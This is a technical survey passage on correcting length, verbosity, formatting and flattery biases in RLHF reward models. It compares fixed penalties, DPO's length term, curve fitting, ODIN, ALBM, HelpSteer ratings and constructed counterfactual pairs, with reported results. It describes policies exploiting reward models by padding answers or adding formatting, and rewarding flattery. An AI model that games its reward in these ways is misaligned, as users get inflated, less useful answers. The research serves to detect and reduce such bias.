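The only parameter to fit is α, which developers usually choose by trial. The right value depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which training barely constrains. Huang and colleagues followed earlier work and used 0.001 per character, or roughly 0.4 per 100 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues used 4 or 8 per 100 tokens with a different reward model. When Huang and colleagues applied their single value to many reward models serving as judges, it helped most of them, made one worse and made no difference to another.

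The effect of the penalty also depends on how much the answers differ in length. In RewardBench, 60% of answer pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40% in AlpacaEval, so the same α changes many more rankings in AlpacaEval. A penalty tuned on one dataset may be too strong on another.

One advantage of a fixed penalty over a regression is that the developer can set α from better evidence than the correlation between reward and length. Suppose padding an answer by 100 tokens raises people's preference for it by 0.2 in log-odds and raises its reward by 0.5. If people's preference is justified, the excess is 0.3, so α should be 0.003 per token. In the worked example, this method would give a slope of 0.5, whereas the regression gives 0.9.

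Without such evidence, the penalty can cut useful text along with padding. *CoLD* (2025) tested a length penalty on reward models that score the steps of mathematical solutions. Used alone, the penalty shortened the solutions without improving correctness and could lower accuracy, which the paper attributes to the loss of useful reasoning steps. Shortening answers can also affect other attributes. In a test by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made the policy overconfident.

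A fixed penalty is a sensible starting point for a single reward model whose length bias is roughly linear, and any more elaborate correction should at least outperform it.

### The length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward score from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out where the penalty goes instead. They start from a policy that maximises r(y) − α|y| with the usual KL penalty, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The best such policy gives each answer the probability

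π(y) ∝ π_start(y) × e^((r(y) − α|y|)/β).

Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_start(y)) + α|y| + a constant for the prompt.

The first term on the right is DPO's implicit reward, which we can write as d(y). Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and gives the training loss

loss = −log σ(d(preferred) − d(rejected) + α(|preferred| − |rejected|)).

If the preferred answer is the longer one, the length term already accounts for part of the label, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. The earlier raters add 0.7 to the log-odds for 100 extra tokens. With α = 0.007, the length term for a pair that differs by 100 tokens is also 0.7, so the loss is smallest when d is the same for both answers. Training then leaves their relative odds unchanged instead of multiplying them by 33.

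The term also changes how much each pair affects the policy update. At the start of training, d is zero for every answer, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the weight is 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

The sign is easy to get wrong. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports having to reverse the sign of the term in Park and colleagues' equation. The plus sign above follows from the derivation and gives less weight to pairs whose longer answer won. A developer can check an implementation on a few pairs before training.

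Park and colleagues tested the method with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset. The preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 against 75.7 tokens in the dialogues. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, and the length term brought them close to the lengths of the starting policy's answers. For a given β, the term made no statistically significant difference to the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the answers. But among policies with the same average answer length, a small β with the length term gave win rates almost 20% higher on dialogue and almost 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO with a large β, which keeps answers short by holding the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so it is unlikely to have overrated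 the shortened ones.

They also found that a correction fitted on stored data can miss the bias. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the preference dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the trained policies wrote. A regression on the dataset would have found almost nothing to subtract, even though the bias was already driving the policy. Developers should therefore fit any correction in this section on answers from the policy in training, and refit it as the policy changes.

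The length term needs only the preference pairs and a value for α, so it is the natural choice for a developer who already uses DPO. It makes answers shorter on average but doesn't teach the policy when to be brief. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a 70-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary DPO broke explicit word limits 65.8% of the time. Adding the length term with α = 0.1 reduced this to 45.0%, while training on pairs that included word limits reduced it to 7.1%.

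### Fitting a curve

A fixed penalty per token assumes that each extra token raises the reward by the same amount. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the bias as a curve, using locally weighted regression (LOWESS). To find the typical reward at a given length, LOWESS selects a fixed share of all answers, those closest to that length, and fits a straight line to them, giving the closest ones the most weight. The line's value at that length is the estimate. LOWESS then repeats the fit with less weight on answers far from the line, so that a few odd scores don't bend the curve. The corrected reward is the original reward minus the curve's value at the answer's length.

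The method needs only answers with their scores and lengths. Correcting 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred are enough to fit the curve. Because the method uses no labels, it depends on the assumption that length is irrelevant to quality. In the worked example, the assumed correlation between q and l is 0, but the true correlation is 0.4. A flexible curve doesn't fix this, because it reproduces the slope of 0.9 just as a straight line does.

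On RewardBench, the fitted curve cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02 across 33 reward models, while a fixed penalty only reduced it to 0.21. Applying the fixed penalty and then fitting the curve raised the benchmark score by 3.1 points on average, though four models lost accuracy, by about one point at worst. The curve reversed more preferences in models with more length bias. The same method applied to counts of headers, lists and bold passages raised the score by 1.9 points.

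The team then used corrected rewards to choose the preference pairs for DPO, with two policies and two reward models. This raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for one policy and 7 for the other, compared with uncorrected rewards. The fixed penalty achieved most of this gain. The benchmark somewhat favours the corrections, because the benchmark and the corrections both remove the effect of length, and both can penalise a long answer that deserved to win. Eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following do not have this problem. DPO lowered the average score on these tests, and either correction method reduced the drop.

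Huang and colleagues fit one curve to the answers to all prompts together, which can make the length bias worse. In the earlier example of the router question and the contract summary, a line through all six answers slopes downwards by 0.5 per 100 tokens. Subtracting this line adds reward for length, so the corrected reward rises by 1.5 per 100 tokens within each prompt instead of 1. This happens even though the correlation between reward and length across all six answers is now exactly zero. To avoid this, a developer can subtract each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting. That leaves only the differences between answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a policy can exploit. Lamparth and colleagues have since tested the method under optimisation.

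Fitting a curve makes most sense when the developer can't retrain the reward model and length is only weakly related to quality on the prompts in question. If length does carry some information about quality, the developer can subtract only a fraction of the curve. In the worked example, subtracting half the fitted slope would give a correlation of 0.999 with quality, but only because the bias happens to be about half the slope. The developer couldn't learn that from the rewards and lengths alone.

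Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, correct for the curve during training. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model. A second, much smaller neural network then learns to predict the reward from the length of each answer alone. In the last stage, the reward model continues to learn from the preference labels, with an added penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, because the curve changes as the reward model does. The reward model learns to score answers without the curve, so its scores need no subtraction when it is used.

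On dialogue data, the fitted curve rose steeply and linearly up to about 100 tokens, then was almost flat and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token takes three times as much off a 300-token answer as off a 100-token one, though their bias would be nearly the same. A penalty strong enough for short answers would therefore overcorrect long ones.

The team trained the reward models on 30,000 preference pairs and tested them on 5,000 others. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The ordinary model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with people 80.7% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer and 56.9% when they had chosen the shorter one, a gap of 24 points. A fixed penalty reduced the gap to 21 points and FiMi-RM reduced it to 8, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. A policy trained by DPO on FiMi-RM's choices wrote answers averaging 174 tokens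 instead of 254. The win rate against the starting policy, uncorrected for length, rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. Because the judge tends to favour longer answers, this rise is better evidence of real improvement than a length-controlled score.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reason to prefer longer answers in some tasks, in which case the right correlation is not zero. Their method has this weakness, as does Huang and colleagues' curve. It also requires the preference data and computing power to train a reward model, so it suits a developer who is already training one and has found that the effect of length is not linear.

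### Subtracting a predicted verbosity score

Token counts are a rough measure of wordiness, since a 400-token answer may be padded or dense. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, subtract a verbosity rating instead. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small additional network weights the ratings according to the prompt, so that safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem.

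Those weights can't be negative, which makes the correction necessary. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and a sum with only positive weights can't cancel a bias that nearly all its parts share. The team therefore replaced each rating r_i with

r_i − λ_i × (predicted verbosity),

and chose each λ_i so that the corrected rating had zero rank correlation with predicted verbosity on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers. They made the correction before training the network that sets the weights, so that it learned to combine ratings already stripped of verbosity.

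Here the developer must fit the verbosity rating, using answers that raters have scored for verbosity, and then fit one λ for each of the other ratings. Separate values of λ are useful because a rating that hardly depends on verbosity changes little. Each λ still has the problem of the 0.9 slope, because if thorough answers really are more helpful, setting the correlation to zero removes some of the credit for that helpfulness. Zero correlation between each rating and verbosity also doesn't guarantee zero correlation for the final score, because the weights on the ratings change from prompt to prompt.

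ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for an ordinary reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The paper reports no results for the model without the verbosity correction, so the gain could come entirely from the separate ratings and the variable weights. The approach suits a developer who already has ratings on several scales and wants to see which of them a correction changes. A developer with only preference pairs would have to collect verbosity ratings first.

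## Training a separate output for the attribute

A developer can also correct for an attribute while training the reward model. One part of the model learns how the attribute affects people's choices, another part learns everything else, and the developer discards the first part before optimising a policy. The length term in Park and colleagues' version of DPO works like this, except that the developer sets the size of the length effect by hand instead of learning it from the data, as the methods below do.

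### A small model that absorbs length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models side by side on the same preference pairs. The main one has 7 billion parameters and the other 560 million. They combine the two with a product of experts, a technique that multiplies the outputs of several models. The effect is easiest to see with preference probabilities. If the main model's score gap for a pair is m and the small model's is s, multiplying their two probabilities and rescaling gives

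P(A over B) = σ(m + s).

When raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 67% of the time, the combined scores of the two answers have to differ by 0.7. If the small model supplies all of that difference, the main model can score the answers equally. Discarding the small model then removes the preference for length, because only the main model gives rewards during reinforcement learning.

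This works only if the small model, rather than the main one, learns about length. The loss doesn't ensure that, because the fit would be just as good if the main model supplied the 0.7. Shen and colleagues make the small model likely to pick up simple patterns by limiting its size, training it at a higher learning rate and adding random noise to its input, all without measuring length. The noise blurs the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact.

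The method reduced length bias but did not remove it. In reward models built on three different language models, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. In one comparison, PPO made a policy's answers 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the main model. Human judges gave the policy trained with the main model 57% of the points against the other policy, counting a tie as half a point.

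The small model may have learned more than length, since its accuracy on held-out pairs was within one percentage point of the main model's. Either shallow patterns predict these labels almost as well as the content does, or the small model also learned something about quality, which the developer then discards. Zhao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in FiMi-RM by giving their small network only the answer's length.

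### Two outputs on shared features

*ODIN* uses a single model with two outputs and tells one of them explicitly to track length. A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. ODIN has two sets of weights, W_Q for quality and W_L for length, so every answer gets two scores, r_Q and r_L. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

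- ranking loss = −log σ((r_Q + r_L of the preferred answer) − (r_Q + r_L of the rejected answer))
- length loss = |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)
- orthogonality loss = |W_Q · W_L|

The ranking loss is the usual one, applied to the sum of the two scores. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with the token count and the quality score has no correlation with the token count.

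The orthogonality loss pushes the length weights W_L and the quality weights W_Q to be perpendicular. Suppose there are only two features and W_L is (1, 0), so the length score is the first feature. If W_Q is (0.6, 0.8), raising the first feature by 1 also raises the quality score by 0.6, whereas if W_Q is (0, 1), the quality score doesn't change. Orthogonal weights are not enough, because the second feature might also rise with length, and the length loss has to discourage that.

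Training could make the orthogonality loss zero by setting W_Q to zero, because every answer would then have a quality score of 0, which has no correlation with length. The length score could still predict preferences alone, but discarding it would leave every answer with a score of 0. To prevent this, the team applies weight normalisation to both sets of weights, which separates the direction of a weight vector from its size, so training can't satisfy the losses by shrinking W_Q to zero.

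In the worked example from the previous section, the labels are best explained by q + 0.5l, and quality and length have a correlation of 0.4. The length loss makes r_L a multiple of l, and r_Q is uncorrelated with l only if that multiple is 0.9. The quality score should therefore converge to q − 0.4l, the same score that subtracting a fitted line left, so a separate output doesn't solve overcorrection. Its advantage is that the model can reshape its features during training, so it isn't limited to removing a straight line from a finished score. Although the loss uses only linear correlation, the rank correlations also fell to about zero.

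The team trained the models on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. People had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column is worked out from them:

| Reward model | Accuracy overall | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | How often the model picks the longer answer |
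|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 | 78 |
| Two outputs, no orthogonality loss | 70.1 | 83.3 | 44.8 | 74 |
| Full ODIN | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 | 73 |

Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, at a cost of 0.9 points of accuracy.

Policies trained on the quality score also did better. GPT-4, the judge, favours long answers, so the team compared policies with the same average length. At 210 tokens and above, policies trained on ODIN scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary model's policies had a length penalty, a cap on rewards and a larger search for good settings. Eight college students compared answers at three matched lengths and preferred ODIN's at each one, by a margin that grew with length.

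### The gap that remains

ODIN's quality score is still 37 points more accurate when the preferred answer is the longer one. The gap was 47.5 points for the ordinary model, so removing nearly all of the score's correlation with length narrowed the gap by less than a quarter.

Part of the gap may be justified, since longer answers are often better. But the quality score picks the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, while people picked it in 66%. A model that judged only quality should not pick the longer answer more often than the people it learned from, unless their labels were so noisy that they often missed a better long answer. More likely, the score still relies on length or on something that comes with length.

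The length loss allows this because it measures correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts. The reward model reads the prompt, so it can lower that correlation by giving low scores to every answer on prompts that attract long answers, without changing which answer it prefers for any prompt. *ODIN* doesn't report within-prompt correlations, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from this. A developer can find out by correlating the difference in score with the difference in length across pairs of answers to the same prompt, and could also use that correlation in the loss.

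### Why the attribute needs a measurement

Each output beyond the first needs its own supervision. The ranking loss depends only on the sum r_Q + r_L, so moving any quantity from one score to the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Without the length loss, the model could put quality in the output the developer intends to discard. *ODIN* cites a theoretical result that a model can't separate the underlying factors in its data without either supervision or built-in assumptions. Shen and colleagues rely on the assumption that a small model with noisy input will learn length first.

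Length is easy to supervise because a program can count tokens. For flattery, the developer would need raters or a classifier to score how much each training answer flatters the user. If the scores miss subtle flattery, it stays in the quality output. Correcting for a second attribute requires a third output and its own measurements. An unnamed attribute stays in the quality output because no loss trains the model to remove it. The paper tested only length and left other attributes to later work.

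### When people want a longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that discarding length is wrong on some prompts. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants detail, they argue, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. Their method, ALBM, keeps the length output and adds a third output that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

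reward = r_Q + w(prompt) × r_L.

The other losses resemble ODIN's, except that each of the two scores must also predict preferences by itself. The extra outputs make scoring an answer only 0.75% slower.

They trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter language model as ODIN. They compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model, with ODIN and with a model trained on data balanced so that long and short answers won equally often. Accuracies are in per cent:

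| Reward model | Accuracy overall | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Rank correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 80.6 | 35.8 | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 55.7 | 62.8 | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | −0.02 |

The paper labels pairs "length-sensitive" (third column) if the longer answer won and "length-neutral" (fourth column) if the shorter one won. The label doesn't depend on the question, so a question that needs a long answer counts as length-neutral if the shorter answer was better. The table therefore shows that ALBM has a smaller length bias than the ordinary model and avoids ODIN's overcorrection, but not that it recognises which prompts call for long answers.

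A separate experiment tests that more directly. The team took questions from four online forums, including ones on cooking and legal advice, lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy depended on which answer was lengthened. ALBM tended to rely more on length in forums where length correlated more strongly with human ratings, while ODIN's reliance stayed low in all four. With only four forums, this evidence is suggestive at best.

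The weight w(prompt) is trained on the same labels that contain the bias. If raters reward padding on certain prompts, the best-fitting weight on those prompts rewards padding too. In the worked example, the weighted sum that fits the labels best is again q + 0.5l, which restores the bias. The other losses work against this, and in practice ALBM relied on length less than the ordinary model, but nothing in the training separates length that people need from length that merely impresses them. Keeping length in the reward also lets the policy exploit it. After PPO, ALBM's policy wrote answers averaging 228 tokens, compared with 198 before training, 206 with ODIN and 261 with the ordinary reward model.

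GPT-4o compared answers from these policies with answers from the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, and ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%. The answers were not matched for length, so some of ALBM's lead over ODIN may come from its longer answers. In four further tests, on other data or with other language models, ALBM was more accurate than ODIN every time but less accurate than the ordinary reward model in three. ALBM suits developers who have checked that the raters' preference for length is mostly sound, and whose users want long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

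### Two re-tests of ODIN

Bu and colleagues' comparison also tested ODIN independently, with worse results than the original experiment. On WebGPT, ODIN lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 in the original. The model had been more accurate when the longer answer won, but with ODIN it was more accurate when the shorter one won. The results also varied with the data and the language model. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on a set of multi-turn dialogues but by 6.3 on Stack. With a 13-billion-parameter model it fell by 4.6 points, while the correlation with length barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.23.

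*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) compares its own method, training on constructed preference pairs, with a version of ODIN rebuilt on OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion parameters. On Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, ODIN was right 46.3% of the time and the ordinary reward model 24.9%. On RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%, ODIN scored 49.6% and the ordinary model 48.6%. With reward models this weak, a score near 50% on the Arena pairs could mean either that ODIN ignores length or that it can't tell good answers from bad ones.

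The policy trained on it wrote answers half as long as those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, and its answers were worse. An AI judge preferred them to a fixed reference model's answers 11.3% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the ordinary reward model's policy and 25.7% for the policy before reinforcement learning. Correcting for length gave win rates of 12.2%, 19.0% and 17.0%, which narrowed the differences but kept the order.

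Neither paper was meant to repeat the original experiment. Bu and colleagues used different preference data and gave every method the same learning rate, whereas the original team tried three rates and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. Bu and colleagues also compared policies at a single training step, without matching answer lengths. Kim and colleagues changed the language model, and their reward models were too weak for their accuracy to be very informative. Both papers used ODIN as a baseline for a new method, which gave the teams less reason to tune it well. The re-tests don't overturn the original result, but they show that the loss of accuracy may not stay small in other setups. Before discarding the length output, a developer should compare the accuracy of r_Q alone with that of an ordinary reward model on the two kinds of pair in their own data.

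### Rating several attributes separately

A developer can ask people to rate an attribute instead of inferring its effect from preferences. *HelpSteer* (2023) provides 37,000 samples with separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), collected ratings from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes for two answers to each of 10,681 prompts, with at least three raters per answer. Its reward model has five outputs and learns by regression to predict each rating directly instead of predicting which answer wins.

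Raters judged verbosity relative to what the prompt asked for, so two answers of equal length can get different ratings. This partly answers Bu and colleagues' objection, because a long answer is rated less verbose when the question needs one. But the top rating covers both repetition and rich detail, so a high verbosity rating does not necessarily indicate padding.

To get a single number, a developer multiplies each output by a weight and adds them up:

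| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |

The paper gives the first weight for the larger model as "0, 3", evidently a misprint for 0.3, because the list would otherwise have one entry too many. Its weights for the smaller model match those recommended in the model card for NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*.

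An example from the raters' guidelines shows the effect of the negative weight on verbosity. The prompt asks whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 0 for complexity and verbosity, for a total of 7.6 with the smaller model's weights. A full sentence giving the same answer gets 3 for helpfulness, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, for a total of 6.7. Without the verbosity term it would score 7.5, almost as much as the one-word answer.

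Wang and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the ones that scored best on RewardBench, then reported results on the same benchmark (92.0% for the larger model), so the scores are somewhat inflated. The weights are also the same for all prompts, unlike those in ArmoRM. When they trained policies with PPO, they dropped the negatively weighted verbosity output, much as ODIN discards its length output, and used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence as the reward.

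The policy's answers nevertheless stayed about the same length, averaging 1,514 characters before PPO and 1,497 after it, whereas the answers from Singhal and colleagues' policies had grown longer. The ratings probably explain much of the difference. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06 in the new data, down from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer dataset, so the reward model had little correlation to learn. The PPO run was also short, at 64 steps. The paper doesn't compare the model with a single-output model trained on the same helpfulness ratings, so we can't tell how much the separate verbosity output contributed.

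Raters' explanations of their choices are consistent with this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model sorted the reasons raters gave for preferring one answer to another. About 90% of the explanations mentioned qualities close to the five attributes, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user. This is only weak evidence that style had no influence, since people may not notice that length or confidence has swayed them.

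Giving each attribute its own output also doesn't guarantee that the outputs measure different things. Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness and verbosity scores that the 340-billion-parameter model gave to right and wrong answers in concise and detailed versions. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, whereas a working correctness output would rate the right answers higher whatever their style. A wrong answer in these subjects may differ from the right one by a single step, and a verbosity rating doesn't help the model find that step.

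Later work at NVIDIA relies less on separate outputs. *llama 3 1 nemotron 70b reward*, a newer reward model trained on HelpSteer2 data, returns a single score, and NVIDIA now lists the hosted version of the 340-billion-parameter model as deprecated. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small language model whose reasoning and answers both grew much longer during reinforcement learning. The developers added length penalties based on comparing an answer with others in its group. Alternately tightening and loosening these penalties improved accuracy while still keeping answers shorter.

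## Adding preference pairs that isolate the attribute

A developer can also change the preference pairs so that an ordinary reward model trained on them doesn't learn the bias, which removes the need for a separate output to absorb it. Discarding some pairs is easier, but writing new ones is more precise.

### Balancing the existing pairs

To correct for length, Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the preferred and the rejected answer, in steps of ten tokens. They then dropped pairs at random until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of difference. For example, if the preferred answer was about 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 300, they would drop 200 of the 500.

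Balancing has much the same weakness as subtracting a fitted curve. Suppose the longer answer wins 67% of the pairs with a given length difference. Balancing keeps about half of those wins and all of the losses, which halves the odds that the longer answer wins, lowering its log-odds by 0.7. It does this to every pair with that length difference, including those in which the longer answer won because it was more useful.

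In the worked example, where the labels follow q + 0.5l, the log-odds that the longer answer wins rise by about 0.7 per unit of extra length. This is below the regression slope of 0.9 because differences in quality unrelated to length make the winner harder to predict. A reward model trained on the balanced pairs would therefore learn roughly q − 0.2l, which still penalises length, but about half as much as the regression did.

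Balancing was costly on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets. Accuracies are in per cent, and the correlations are between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5 | 52.6 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0 | 61.9 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0 | 73.1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

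The balanced WebGPT model was less accurate than the rule of always picking the longer answer, which is right 55.7% of the time. A likely reason is that the original model had learned little from WebGPT apart from length. The smaller dataset is probably not the main reason, because balancing has to discard at least 11% of the pairs on WebGPT and at least 26% on RLCD, yet accuracy fell more on WebGPT. On RLCD, the balanced model still strongly favoured long answers, perhaps because other features of the winning answers are correlated with length in that dataset.

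Results after PPO were just as uneven. The policy trained on the balanced Stack reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 before training, and simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the balanced policy's answers 44% of the time. The paper gives no policy result for WebGPT.

In their comparison with ALBM, Bu and colleagues found that balancing WebGPT lowered accuracy by only 3 points overall, but by 25 points on the pairs in which the longer answer had won. PPO then made the policy's answers too short, shrinking them from 198 tokens to 125. When GPT-4o compared them with the answers of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, the balanced policy won 25% of the time and lost 45%.

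Developers still balance their data because it takes a few lines of code. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), for example, combines balanced sampling with a linear length penalty in the training loss to keep length bias from distorting the reward models it uses to choose training data. Balancing is a reasonable first step if the developer then checks accuracy separately on pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter answer won.

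### A few hundred pairs can create a bias

Removing pairs works less well for an attribute that a reward model can learn from very few examples. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that formatting is one such attribute. They made 200 test pairs each for bold text and lists, matching every formatted answer with a copy that had the formatting removed. An unbiased reward model should prefer the formatted version half the time.

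They then trained reward models on UltraFeedback after deleting every pair that contained the format, and added a small number of pairs in which a formatted answer beat its plain copy. The table shows how often the resulting models preferred the formatted version, in per cent:

| Biased pairs added | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
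| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The last row corresponds to at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs are enough, probably because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so the model can fit the label only by changing how it scores formatting. In an ordinary pair, dozens of differences could explain why one answer won.

Zhang and colleagues take the 57.5% in the first row as evidence that filtering leaves some bias behind. This evidence is weak, because the margin of error on 200 pairs is about 7 points. In a later experiment, they deleted all pairs with bold text or lists, and a reward model trained on the remaining pairs showed almost no preference for either (49.0% and 52.5%).

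The drawbacks of filtering are clearer. That deletion removed 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy fell by four to eight points in each of RewardBench's four categories. Even when the team used the filtered reward model from the first experiment to choose pairs for DPO, the trained policy used more bold text and lists than before, although it already used both heavily.

They had more success with a second output of the kind used in ODIN, trained to track the number of bold words and list items. Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of the answers in some datasets, so many training batches contain none, and the correlation can't be measured in them. The team grouped the pairs with formatting together and skipped the correlation loss in batches without formatting. The corrected model preferred bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0%, and lost at most about one point in any RewardBench category.

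Correcting for other attributes gives little protection against formatting bias. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues corrected for verbosity, still preferred the bold version of an answer 98% of the time. Another group fine-tuned a public reward model, FsfairX, on pairs written to remove several other biases. The model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Published corrections rarely include checks of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 of them and found none that reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved to another attribute.

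### Constructing a corrective pair

If a few hundred biased pairs can create a preference for bold text, a few hundred pairs of the opposite kind may remove one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes a recipe for making them:

1. Label both answers in each existing pair for the attribute. A script can measure length, and the team had GPT-4o label list structure, jargon and vagueness.
2. Select pairs in which neither answer has the attribute.
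3. Ask a language model to rewrite the rejected answer so that it has the attribute, changing as little else as possible.
4. Label the original preferred answer as the winner over the rewritten one, and fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs.

In an invented example for jargon, the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" The preferred answer explains that the starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises and that freezing the loaf nearly stops this. The rejected answer is "Bread goes stale because it dries out." Its rewritten version, "Staling results from progressive desiccation of the crumb matrix," gives the same incomplete explanation in more technical words.

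Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 2.0, the rejected answer 1.2, and the rejected answer rewritten with jargon 2.4. It ranks the original pair correctly, with a loss of 0.37. In the new pair, it scores the wrong answer 0.4 higher, with a loss of 0.91. Training pushes the two scores in a pair apart with a strength of 1 − σ(score of the winner − score of the loser), which is 0.31 for the original pair and 0.60 for the new one. The new pair therefore has about twice the effect, and the most direct way to reduce its loss is to stop adding 1.2 points for jargon.

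The new pair differs in quality as well as jargon, so the model could also reduce the loss by raising its score for the explanation about starch. This is harmless, but these are not strict counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the attribute.

A more serious problem is that the loss keeps falling after the bias has gone. If the model adds a points for jargon, the new pair has a gap of 0.8 − a. The loss is 0.37 at a = 0 and 0.15 at a = −1, when the model deducts a point for jargon. Only the other training data and early stopping keep the model from penalising jargon more and more heavily.

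A developer who wants the model to ignore jargon could add a mirror image of each new pair, in which the preferred answer, rewritten with jargon, beats the plain rejected answer. The mirror pair has a gap of 0.8 + a. The sum of the two losses is smallest at a = 0, because favouring or penalising jargon raises the loss on one pair by more than it lowers the loss on the other.

The right version depends on what people think of the attribute when the content stays the same. If they dislike it, the one-sided pairs push the reward model in the right direction. If they don't care, the mirrored pairs are safer. If they like it about as much as the reward model does, the developer shouldn't add pairs at all. The developer therefore needs human judgements on altered answers before building the training set.

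### Results for five attributes

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* collected human judgements for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, it used RATE's double rewriting to produce a pair of answers to each of 100 questions, one with more of the attribute and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The paper then compared the majority choices with those of four public reward models, which had between about 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

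The reward models favoured the version with more of the attribute in over 60% of cases on average, and their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%, a rate called miscalibration. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, and the reward models 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, and the reward models 47.5%.

Averaged across the five attributes, having more of an attribute correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The reward model was therefore, on average, rewarding attributes that these people mildly disliked.

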